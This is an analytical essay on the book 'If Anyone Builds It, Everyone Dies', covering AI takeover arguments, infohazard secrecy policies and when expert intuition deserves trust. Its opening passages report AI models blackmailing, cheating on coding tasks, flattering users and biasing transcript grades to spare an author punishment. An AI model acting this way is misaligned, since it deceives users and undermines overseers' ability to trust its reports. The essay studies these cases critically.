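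Some evidence comes from real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehavior in the supplement, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ChatGPT's extreme flattery after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behavior is rare and distinctly human, whereas the theory predicts alien motives. Human-like cheating is still a problem, because the developers didn't want it. But the list doesn't show that alignment gets worse as capabilities improve, and Barnett and colleagues point out that models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

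The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must want anything, and later added a note about an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. When told that a negative judgment would get the author "punished", the models judged positively about 74% of the time. When told that a positive judgment would bring the punishment, they did so 3% of the time. The models apparently had a preference of their own, which was to spare the author. That preference was kind, so the experiment is better evidence that AI will want things than that it will want the wrong things.

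### Whether there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI could kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work on the first attempt after it. They defend this mostly by comparison. Kraus (2025) picks out three comparisons in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run away faster than operators can react; and computer security, where an intelligent enemy looks for every gap. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 10* promises more detail on how informative such comparisons are.

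In a discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commenter offered a comparison that supports the opposite conclusion. The commenter agreed that the two periods differ but noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. We can't tell from an argument this abstract which kind of difference we face. The 2022 group put off explaining why alignment techniques would fail, and one member later doubted that the techniques would usually prove fundamentally inadequate.

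Kraus finds no clear reason to expect AI to go straight from being safe to study to being too powerful to stop, and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are assuming it will. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the stage in between with Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI spends years at that stage, developers will have chances to find and fix faults.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument doesn't need a fast takeoff, only AI that keeps improving until it surpasses us. Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, disagrees in *More Was Possible* (2025). Collier notes that fast takeoff gets two sentences in the book's introduction. Without assuming a fast takeoff, Collier finds it very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

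Collier is right about the certainty. However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody can rehearse that. But if progress is gradual, that system will closely resemble the last one engineers tested safely, so a method that worked on the earlier system has a good chance of working on the later one. Byrnes partly answers this by pointing out that humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. An AI that learns for itself could also develop unfamiliar capabilities without anyone building a new model. That would make tests before release less useful, but developers could still monitor the system as it changed.

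### What specialists wanted from the book

Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter with the main argument for misalignment contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented company, but effectively no empirical research. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* similarly criticizes the book for lacking an analysis of what machines can do, such as coming up with scientific hypotheses.

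Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the general public and satisfied some of their readers. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* had wanted a simple, clear version of an argument that Yudkowsky had scattered over more than a million words, and mostly got it from the book. But a specialist would want to know, for example, how the argument accounts for the way neural networks learn. A vast number of functions fit the same training data, and training tends to find simple ones, so it matters whether the simplest fit is safe. Yudkowsky's refusal in 2021 did not concern that question.

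### Striking out the undisclosed parts

The step from a misaligned superintelligence to catastrophe doesn't depend on a secret either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Their reasons are that chips switch far faster than neurons fire and that an AI could copy itself in minutes. Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that tighter security at AI companies and biology labs would hinder the AI, as would cheaper models that monitored it for signs of malice.

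Now suppose that someone deletes Yudkowsky's account of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, along with his list of what AI systems lacked.

| Premise | Status | What survives the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize far | Argued in public, with evidence since 2025 | Nearly all of it |
| They do so abruptly | Supported by analogy; a confident version rests on undisclosed reasons | A jump is possible |
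| Alignment doesn't keep up | Argued in public, mainly from analogy; evidence is mixed | A serious risk |
| Earlier safety methods fail | Supported only by analogy | Plausible, but less so if progress is gradual |
| Catastrophe follows | Argued in public | Plausible if the other premises hold |

The stated case still supports a warning, but not near-certainty. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say we can drop the premise of abruptness, which leaves four premises. If the conclusion needs all four, reaching 99.5% requires them to average about 99.9% each, with each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. A reader who gives each premise 90% ends up at 66%, which is still an appalling risk.

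Yudkowsky and Soares would object to treating the case as a single chain. They write in the supplement that an outcome is easy to predict when almost all pathways lead to it, and that a hundred stories might persuade people better than one. They had room for only one story, so readers have to take the others largely on trust.

Publishing the secret wouldn't be enough to justify the 99.5%. A correct account of how humans pulled ahead could make a jump look more likely, and so make tested safety methods more likely to fail. But it wouldn't strengthen the argument about goals, which is one of the parts of the case that most needs support.

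The case is stronger when it is limited to superintelligence built with something like current techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares often limit their claim this way, but their title does not. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is quite sympathetic to the limited claim but has a "huge problem" with the way they slide between the two claims. Developers can't yet read a model's goals from the billions of numbers that make it up, and their models still sometimes cheat. Those public facts are a good reason not to build a superintelligence with today's methods, but they can't show that nobody will find better methods in time.

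## Would publishing the reasoning help anyone build dangerous AI?

Publishing Yudkowsky's list of what GPT-3 lacked would have done harm only if four things were true. The list had to be correct, since a wrong theory of intelligence would mostly waste the time of anyone who tried it. It had to contain something AI developers didn't already know. They had to notice it and use it. And it had to speed up work on capabilities more than it helped work on safety.

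Suppose an idea would bring dangerous AI six months closer if it were both correct and new. The six months already allows for the chance that developers ignore the idea, and for any help it gives to safety. A reader who gives it a 10% chance of being correct, and a 20% chance of being new if it is correct, should expect publication to cost:

0.10 × 0.20 × 6 months = 0.12 months

That's less than four days. If both percentages were 50%, the answer would be 1.5 months. The 20% has to be conditional on the idea being correct, which tends to lower it, because well-funded laboratories are more likely to have already found an idea that works than one that doesn't.

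So the more confident speakers are in an idea, the stronger their own case for withholding it. Someone who is 90% sure that an idea is right and gives it a 50% chance of being new expects to lose 2.7 months by publishing it. A listener who gives the same idea a 10% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being new sees almost no danger in publishing it and would like to read it. Both are consistent, so Ngo could reasonably ask for the explanation and Yudkowsky could reasonably refuse.

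This calculation leaves out the good that publication does. A correct argument might persuade people, and critics might find the mistake in a wrong one. If p is the chance that the idea is correct, the balance is:

p × (benefit of a correct argument − expected harm of a correct idea) + (1 − p) × benefit of exposing a mistake

Suppose that publishing a correct argument would do as much good as an extra month of preparation, that a correct idea would take away three months on average, and that exposing a mistake would add half a month. Someone who is 90% sure the argument is correct should then keep quiet, because publishing would lose 1.75 months on balance. Someone who is 10% sure should want it published, for a gain of a quarter of a month. The break-even point is 20%. But if a correct argument would do more good than harm, everyone should want it published, however sure they are. Yudkowsky's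 dilemma assumes that the harm is always larger, and he didn't say how he weighed the two.

Even a few days can matter when the stakes are high enough. If each extra month of preparation cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, 0.12 months would save about 960,000 lives on average. But higher stakes also increase the benefits of publishing, so they aren't enough on their own to justify withholding the reasoning.

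### The case for caution

These calculations rest on guesses, and some ideas have uses that nobody foresees. Publication can't be undone, whereas a researcher who waits can still publish later. So even someone who thinks publishing is slightly better on average may want to wait if they expect to learn more soon.

Leaving the decision to individuals is also risky, because one publication is enough to do the damage. Suppose ten researchers independently have the same idea, which would be harmful to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it's safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. They recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others would decide, even when they think they should go ahead.

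The unilateralist's curse is worst when many people hold the idea, but then developers have probably heard of it too. A group that gives every member a veto has the opposite problem. If each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, the group will block it about 65% of the time.

*Internal Infohazard Policy*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in July 2022, sorts projects into three levels. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, only certain groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree, which gives each member something close to a veto. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, among others, as one of the outsiders.

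Conjecture gave two main reasons for being so strict. First, some leaks do little damage and others do a great deal, and people usually can't tell beforehand which will be which. Second, secrets are hard to keep. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 will is 21%. At 99% each, it is only 74%. So any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start out secret. Staff weren't even supposed to reveal Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the technique.

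The policy still let staff talk freely about an idea that was useful for alignment if they thought it had only a small chance of boosting capabilities. Conjecture also wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food", valuable only when shared. If that's right, making secrecy the default for anything conceivably risky will keep many of these ideas from being shared in order to contain a few dangerous ones.

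Ruthenis (2023), in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, argues that people who are told a secret should keep it even if they think it's nonsense and would do no harm if repeated. ("Exfohazard" is a newer word for information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads.) Researchers disagree widely about AI risk, and somebody's view is closest to the truth. If everyone repeats what looks harmless to them, either the dangerous ideas will leak too or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

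Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid you ever to mention birds by calling them an exfohazard. Ruthenis therefore exempts anything that the listener already knew or later discovers independently. A commenter suggested that if you would have worked out the idea yourself in a week, you should have to keep it secret for only a week. The rule seems sound, and it weakens the case for total secrecy, because someone who is confident that an idea is dangerous can explain it to a listener who doubts the danger but follows the rule.

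In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, MadHatter (2023) starts from the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and adds that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. On this view, a secret shared by several people only gives them a head start over everyone else, so whoever knows one should warn the government and then tell the world.

Conjecture's arithmetic supports the first premise, but the second is false for some kinds of knowledge. When a researcher reveals a flaw in a web browser, the developer can fix it, but knowing how to make a pathogen doesn't protect anyone who lacks a vaccine, and knowing how to build a more capable AI doesn't give anyone a way to control it. A secret that lasts only two years may also be worth keeping if people use that time well. MadHatter acknowledges that others may care more about whether a secret can last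 a long time than whether it can last forever.

### The worry in Soares's team

From 2022 to 2023 Soares loosely mentored a small team studying the sharp left turn. Thomas Kwa, a member, describes the team's caution in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue with Bird Concept and Raemon on the forum LessWrong. The theory was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through their field to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities.

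A reader called this an extraordinary thing to believe, and a member of the team replied with "very rough" estimates. The member gave the mindset a 15% chance of being useful. If it was useful, it had a 15% chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if they talked to lots of people without publishing. The overall risk is then about 2% with care and 7.5% without it, so talking freely adds about five percentage points. The member had once been more confident in some of the methods and would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would triple both overall risks and the difference between them.

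The team was particularly worried that it might have little chance of a big success, perhaps because it was inexperienced, while sharing its ideas carried a 15% chance of large capability externalities whether or not it succeeded. In that scenario, the project could easily do more harm than good. The 15% was an assumption, and was twice the member's highest estimate at the time of writing.

The risk also depends on whether the ideas produce results. If people who spend a year absorbing a way of thinking can't get results from it, that's some evidence that OpenAI wouldn't either. Kwa similarly said that the team was stuck, so its secrets were probably not very dangerous. Kwa thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked in public until it had impressive results and then gone private. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in 2023, found the precautions basically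 reasonable.

Soares also commented that he gave some probability to having ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it. He called this very different from being confident that any of them works, and added that most ideas don't. His position is sensible, and much weaker than the one a reader might infer from the team's secrecy. People also take their ways of thinking with them when they change jobs, and Kwa now works at OpenAI, according to Kwa's LessWrong profile.

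### Millidge's critique and the replies

Beren Millidge, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, came to think that the AI safety community calls far too many things infohazards. He argued in 2023 that people should use the label only when they have strong evidence for four things:

1. The idea substantially advances capabilities, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
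2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
4. It is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

Millidge supported some secrecy. He thought that someone who found a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it. But people had often told him about ideas they considered "super infohazardous", and when they explained them, he recognized ideas that had been in the published literature for years, with very mixed evidence that they worked.

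His explanation was that someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days checking whether it's new, and even less to run an experiment. An apparent gap in the literature may also be a place where several PhD students tried something and failed, since negative results are hard to publish. Without feedback, people keep thinking that dangerous ideas are easy to come up with.

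Millidge also thought the incentives encouraged overclaiming. Claiming to have an infohazard makes a person look both brilliant and responsible, and there's no penalty for exaggerating because nobody can show that a hidden idea is worthless. He compared this to a market in which traders can't bet against an overpriced stock. In a comparison he admitted was less charitable, he imagined a party of socialist intellectuals who all have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to try them. Conjecture had written that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status", but Millidge had seen it become one at organizations he didn't name. He also warned that leaders could use secret reasons to avoid questions or to keep employees from comparing notes.

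His last major objection was that confining safety ideas to a trusted circle puts safety research further behind capabilities research. Capabilities researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers and get quicker feedback from their experiments, and in his view they had no trouble sharing their work. He also doubted that the circle would contain the people with the best ideas, citing Einstein, who was a patent clerk when he did some of his most important work.

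One alignment researcher replied that the danger of an idea depends on who states it. Someone has probably already proposed the next big advance in AI, and nobody listened. Another unknown person could repeat the idea harmlessly, but a famous researcher who repeated it in a keynote speech might do harm. Yudkowsky fits neither case neatly, since many people in AI have read him but few run experiments at his suggestion.

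The same researcher objected to Millidge's second condition. In a world with airplanes but no rockets, an early rocket would perform much worse than an airplane. New rocket fuel wouldn't improve any airplane, but the fuel would still be progress towards rockets. Part of a theory of the human brain could similarly be a step towards AGI long before it improved any existing system. The researcher also suggested asking whether capabilities researchers will find and publish the idea anyway. If so, it may make sense to work on something else until they do, which also saves time if the idea turns out to be wrong.

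Others debated whether one person's idea can matter enough to justify the secrecy. Several groups were close to inventing the transistor, so keeping any one of them quiet would have delayed it very little. Claude Shannon's theory of information, by contrast, seems to have surprised nearly everyone. In 1950 Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published the first efficient code for correcting errors in a message. One side thought this showed how much had depended on Shannon. The other replied that such codes need digital computers, which had only just appeared, so somebody else would soon have thought of them.

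The replies do show that Millidge's second condition is too strict for deciding whether to publish. A theorist can't meet it without building the thing they fear, and a person needs very little justification for keeping an idea to themselves. But Yudkowsky also appealed to his undisclosed theory in a debate. Someone who does this is asking others to give the theory some credit, and it's fair for them to ask whether anyone has tested it or searched the literature.

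### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced a similar decision just before the Second World War. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, feared that Germany would build a bomb. He asked colleagues in America and France not to publish anything about the extra neutrons.

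The Americans held their papers back for a few weeks. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported the neutrons in *Nature* in March 1939 and estimated in April that each split released about 3.5 of them. Joliot-Curie told Szilard that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since news of similar work had already reached the American press. The Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of an immensely powerful explosive. Officials held a first meeting on uranium before the end of the month.

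That publication met all the conditions for harm. Still, several teams had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, and German physicists could have done the same, so publishing probably didn't give Germany much of a head start.

Secrecy may have achieved more in 1940. Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a practical material for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the figure. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption early in 1941, apparently because his graphite was contaminated. The German project came to rely on heavy water from a single factory in Norway. If the Germans had seen the American figure, they could have realized that something was wrong with Bothe's. It's hard to know how much the secrecy mattered, since another German physicist had suspected impurities and the project always had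 far fewer resources than the American one.

The silence was also a clue that fission research had become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build a bomb.

The graphite result was a measurement. Szilard knew it was correct and what it was for, and he could share it with colleagues who put it to use. The closest equivalent in AI would be a training method that a laboratory had tested and its competitors hadn't thought of. A general theory of why humans outthink chimpanzees is more like Szilard's idea of 1933, which was correct but unusable without the discoveries of the next six years.

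### What has changed by 2026

Outsiders now have a much harder time telling whether an idea is new. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic decides case by case what research to release. Each leading laboratory probably knows things that the others don't, so a correct idea that seems new to an outsider may already be in use somewhere. Publishing it would then most help the laboratories that were behind, which someone who fears a race between them might consider a serious harm.

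AI systems also do a growing share of the research. In July 2026 Kwa argued that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly getting more than a twofold boost from AI. The obscurity of an idea or its author therefore offers less protection than it used to, because a research agent can read papers that nobody cites and try ideas that no human would have bothered with.

But it also means that developers would find a good idea sooner without help. If publishing now brings it forward by one month instead of six, the example with 50% in both places comes to a quarter of a month, or about a week. However, developers make more progress in a month than they used to, given the doubling rate METR reported.

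Yudkowsky's list is now more than five years old. Developers have made all their progress since then without it, so they either found the missing pieces or didn't need them. The gaps that he and Soares have since named publicly are not secret.

The list could still be dangerous if it contains something correct that the laboratories and their AI systems have all missed. A reader might give the list a 10% chance of being correct and, if it is correct, a 5% chance of still being new. If publishing a correct and new list would save developers a month, the expected time saved is under four hours. Yudkowsky presumably gives it better odds, and by his own estimate he may still be right not to publish it. But he could publish any item that has since become common knowledge, and readers could check how much of the 2021 list was correct.

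## Can a conviction be well founded if its holder cannot explain it?

Yudkowsky could publish his list of missing capabilities if he stopped thinking it dangerous, but he doesn't know how to convey another part of his case. In September 2021, in a discussion with Ngo that began with how AI might improve itself, he complained about the typical member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many AI safety researchers. He said such people had "no experience with discovering unexpected order", by which he meant finding a simple pattern, relying on it in cases that look nothing like the original ones, and turning out to be right. He had learned much of what he knew this way before he tried to argue for any of it, so trying to convey the real source of his knowledge felt "doomed".

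Yudkowsky knew his theory could sound like one that explains everything. Someone who blames capitalism for everything wrong with the world can also make that idea fit any new case. He thought his listeners had met only theories like that and assumed his was another.

### Expected utility

The pattern they argued about most was expected utility, a standard idea in economics. A decision-maker gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, and then picks the action with the highest total:

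expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

People do something like this without any arithmetic when they take an umbrella because it might rain.

Someone whose choices don't fit the formula can lose money. Suppose Ben prefers tea to coffee, juice to tea, and coffee to juice, and will pay ten cents to swap any drink for one he prefers. If he starts with coffee, he pays for tea, then for juice, then for coffee again, and ends up with his original drink and 30 cents less. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo work through a few dozen cases of this kind, finding a way to take money from each inconsistent agent. Anyone can do those exercises, so this part of the conviction can be explained.

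Yudkowsky also believed that an AI trained until it could solve many new problems would come to weigh outcomes and plans in roughly this way, whether or not its makers intended this. He said he could look at something for a few seconds and see it as steering through time towards a result, while other people saw this only when someone was consciously planning. His prediction that AI will pursue unwanted goals competently depends on this quick recognition, which he couldn't pass on to others.

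### Ngo asks for predictions

Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo program as deeper evidence, since evolution had trained our ancestors to run around the savanna and their descendants went to the moon. He also said the theory predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo replied that any theory can claim successes like these. People have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and he thought predictions made in advance were about the only reliable protection against this.

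Yudkowsky compared this to a skeptic who hears that evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex and replies that everybody already knew it. It's still a real prediction, because without evolution there would be no reason for animals to enjoy sex more than rolling down hills. He said deep theories seldom get credit for such predictions because people had already made them using shallower rules of thumb.

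Yudkowsky was right that old evidence can support a theory, but evidence favors one theory over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. Ngo also expected people to want some things more than others and to look for loopholes, so the likelihood ratio between their views was close to 1.

Yudkowsky didn't claim certainty. If the dispute were about thermodynamics, he said, he would just tell Ngo that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and that would settle it. Here he had only natural selection and human beings to learn from. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks, with less confidence than a map would give. That is hard to reconcile with the 99.5% he gave Kevin Roose. He also asked whether Ngo had demanded predictions from an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which argued for a gradual takeoff. That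 was a fair question, because if neither theory has passed a test, an outsider should be less sure of both.

### Bacteria, planets and engines

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, recognized the experience Yudkowsky had described. He wrote that theories which extend to many new cases have a recognizable look, but that many people have never noticed it. He apologized for knowing no quick way to show them, and suggested studying some physics and economics, then looking for uses of the ideas unlike those taught in class. When another commenter asked what such a theory predicts, he gave an example about bacteria.

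A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B into A, because its surroundings sometimes hold more of one and sometimes more of the other. Doing both at once would waste energy, so we'd expect it to switch one reaction off. Wentworth extended this prediction to the whole cell. At any moment, he said, we should be able to give every substance, including the molecules that carry energy, a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

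Suppose a cell turned A into B, B into C and C back into A, all at the same time, and spent energy worth e on each step. If none of these reactions lost value, then:

value of B ≥ value of A + e

value of C ≥ value of B + e

value of A ≥ value of C + e

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 3e, which is impossible if energy is worth anything. The cell would spend energy to get back to where it started, like Ben with his drinks. A reader who sees that a shopper and a microbe face the same problem has experienced a little of what Yudkowsky and Wentworth were talking about.

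Wentworth also predicted that an organism should value reserves such as fat at a weighted average of their worth in the environments it may face next. If famine has a weight of 20%, and a unit of fat is worth 10 in a famine and 1 otherwise, the unit is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The same 20% should appear in the value of every other reserve, and this part of the prediction could easily turn out false.

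Wentworth hadn't looked for experimental results, so he offered both as advance predictions. He expected some exceptions, because cells also burn energy in order to respond quickly to signals. If a cell broke the rule, he thought biologists would probably find that it was doing something useful they hadn't noticed. The commenter objected that this made the theory sound impossible to refute, and asked which finding would count against it. Wentworth answered that it would count very heavily against the theory if biologists investigated the exception and found nothing new going on.

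Such searches have both succeeded and failed in astronomy. Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers looked for an unknown planet and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet but never found one, and in 1915 Einstein showed that Newton's theory was wrong. So Wentworth's answer is good, as long as somebody carries out the search and accepts a negative result. Biochemists already know of wasteful-looking cycles of reactions, called futile cycles, and some have a use, such as producing heat.

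A commenter called Vaniver made a similar point with thermodynamics. If someone built an engine that seemed to beat Carnot's limit on efficiency, Vaniver would suspect a hidden source of energy and go on believing in thermodynamics. Only many such engines, or a better theory that also explained the old observations, would change Vaniver's mind. This is sensible because the law has held through two centuries of engine building. Expected utility has no comparable record with AI, so an odd result should count for more against it.

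Somebody then pointed out that Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines. A fuel cell makes electricity without first turning its fuel into heat, so the limit doesn't cover it. Anyone using the limit to dismiss a machine first has to check that the machine is a heat engine.

### Whether the theory fits AI

The commenter who had pressed Wentworth argued that even a sound theory needs a separate justification when someone applies it to a new domain. Addition is sound, for example, but a liter of water mixed with a liter of alcohol makes only about 1.9 liters.

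Another commenter, dxu, thought critics were looking for a shortcut. In dxu's view, critics who believed that expected utility wouldn't apply to AGI should name a relevant difference and show that the conclusion depended on it. Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. People have also proposed deep links between AGI and capitalism, and AGI and symbolic logic, and a listener who had to accept each one until somebody refuted it would end up believing them all. Ngo was right, because the person with the theory knows which steps connect it to AI and a critic has to guess them.

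Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea alike. Newton's theory of gravity could have been false, so people needed to see it make successful predictions before believing it. Probability theory and calculus are tools, and nobody would ask Newton to prove that calculus was impressive. Yudkowsky wrote that the useful question is how we know that the real thing ends up close to the abstraction, which is nearly what his critics were asking. He thought a proper explanation would take a series of essays that he didn't have time to write, which suggests that he could explain some of this conviction but hadn't written the explanation down.

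Ngo's trouble began even earlier. Expected utility is precise in textbook problems, but he couldn't tell what it meant for a large neural network. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of his theory, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros told him that some event confirmed "reflexivity", Soros's idea that investors' beliefs change markets. Ngo wanted surprising predictions mainly to help him tell whether the concept was clear or only a suggestive metaphor.

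Yudkowsky had himself given an example of a theory that did not predict what happened. In 2008 he had argued about how far an AI could go by improving itself, but researchers then made a lot of progress by using much more computing power. He said his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that an argument is incorrect if it relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and something does. Yudkowsky agreed.

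One participant advised people with a strong intuition of this kind to trust it and assume they aren't crackpots. Ngo didn't object to Yudkowsky doing so, but was asking what observers should believe when they don't have time to absorb the intuition themselves.

### Knowing more than you can say

People can soundly know many things that they can't explain. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) starts with the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a wrong idea, and still ride well. He argues that we rely on many small cues while attending to the whole they make up. If we turn our attention to the cues, we can no longer perform the skill well, as when a batter looks at the bat and misses the ball. Medical students can memorize the symptoms of a disease, but they have to learn at the bedside how to recognize it.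 A teacher can guide them, but they must discover for themselves whatever the teacher can't put into words.

Polanyi also describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects learned to expect a shock after those syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked which syllables came before the shocks.

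So a conviction can be well founded even if its holder can't explain it or explains it wrongly. Refuting Yudkowsky's stated reasons may therefore not refute his intuition. But in each of Polanyi's cases, something besides confidence showed that the person had the knowledge. The bicycle stayed up, or the shock arrived when the subject expected it. Polanyi wrote that we learn we've made the right small movements by succeeding at the whole performance.

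### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when to believe a professional's hunch. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and gradually drew out the signs they were using. Some of these signs weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then used the signs to create a training program. Someone who says "I can't explain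 it" may therefore have good reasons that the right questions would bring out.

Kahneman had a very different experience in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each one and could tell how they would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed, but he still felt that he could tell.

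Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. The nurses had both. Stock pickers lack the regular environment because prices already reflect any public information that would help. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus that this sort of expertise arises only under specifiable conditions.

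People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Their confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together, so a theory that makes everything fit will make them very confident whether or not it is true.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

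### Judging a proposal and forecasting history

Suppose someone proposes a way to make a powerful AI accept being switched off, and Yudkowsky says within a minute that it won't work. He could well be skilled at judging such proposals, since he has read a lot of them and many contain the same mistakes. When the mistake is logical, he can also describe a case where the proposal fails and see whether its inventor agrees. One commenter compared this to P versus NP, a famous problem about which puzzles computers can solve quickly. Computer scientists have proved that certain methods can't settle it, so they can quickly dismiss many attempts. Those proofs are public, however, and the commenter wanted Yudkowsky to state the obstacles he sees just as explicitly so that people could test them.

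People who predict that a proposal would fail in an AI far smarter than we are get much less feedback, because nobody has such an AI. If researchers also abandon every idea that Yudkowsky dismisses, they will never learn which ones would have worked, and he, like the typhoid doctor, would see only results consistent with his judgment.

Practice with present-day models helps somewhat, because developers can try out many safety methods in days. People who work with the models constantly can therefore develop a reliable sense of how they misbehave. But Kahneman and Klein warn that expertise is usually patchy. They mention firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its structural heat shielding. Years of fighting ordinary fires hadn't taught them the rules that applied there. Someone who understands today's models may be in the same position with a superintelligence. In 2021 Yudkowsky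 was predicting the behavior of machines without having worked with anything close to them.

A long list of failed proposals also says less about the future than it seems to. Imagine that a researcher begins with no idea how often proposals succeed, treating every success rate as equally likely, and then correctly finds a fatal flaw in each of 50. The chance that the next m proposals all fail is:

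(50 + 1) / (50 + m + 1)

The next proposal has a 98% chance of failing. But the chance that the next 100 all fail is 51/151, or about 34%, so at least one will probably work. This calculation treats the proposals as separate attempts with the same chance of success. Yudkowsky thinks they share a deep flaw, in which case new ones may keep failing indefinitely. He needs to explain this flaw, because his success at judging individual proposals can't establish that they all share it.

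Forecasting history is even harder. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They treat such forecasting as practically impossible and ask how anyone could have predicted the 20th century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Predicting whether a company will build superintelligence before governments stop it is the same kind of forecasting.

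Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political events, do well without spelling out a theory. But they practice on many questions that mostly resolve within months, and they get a score. Their success shows that feedback can make up for a missing theory, but Yudkowsky had neither that feedback nor a theory he could convey.

His better reply is that an engineer doesn't need to know who will build a bridge to say that it will fall if it has too little steel. Similarly, the claim that a superintelligence made with today's methods would kill everyone doesn't depend on a view about elections or corporate strategy, so it is more like a judgment about a proposal than a forecast. But engineers have seen bridges fall, and no one has seen a superintelligence. The comparison also supports only this limited claim, not a forecast that catastrophe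 will happen.

### Faraday and Maxwell

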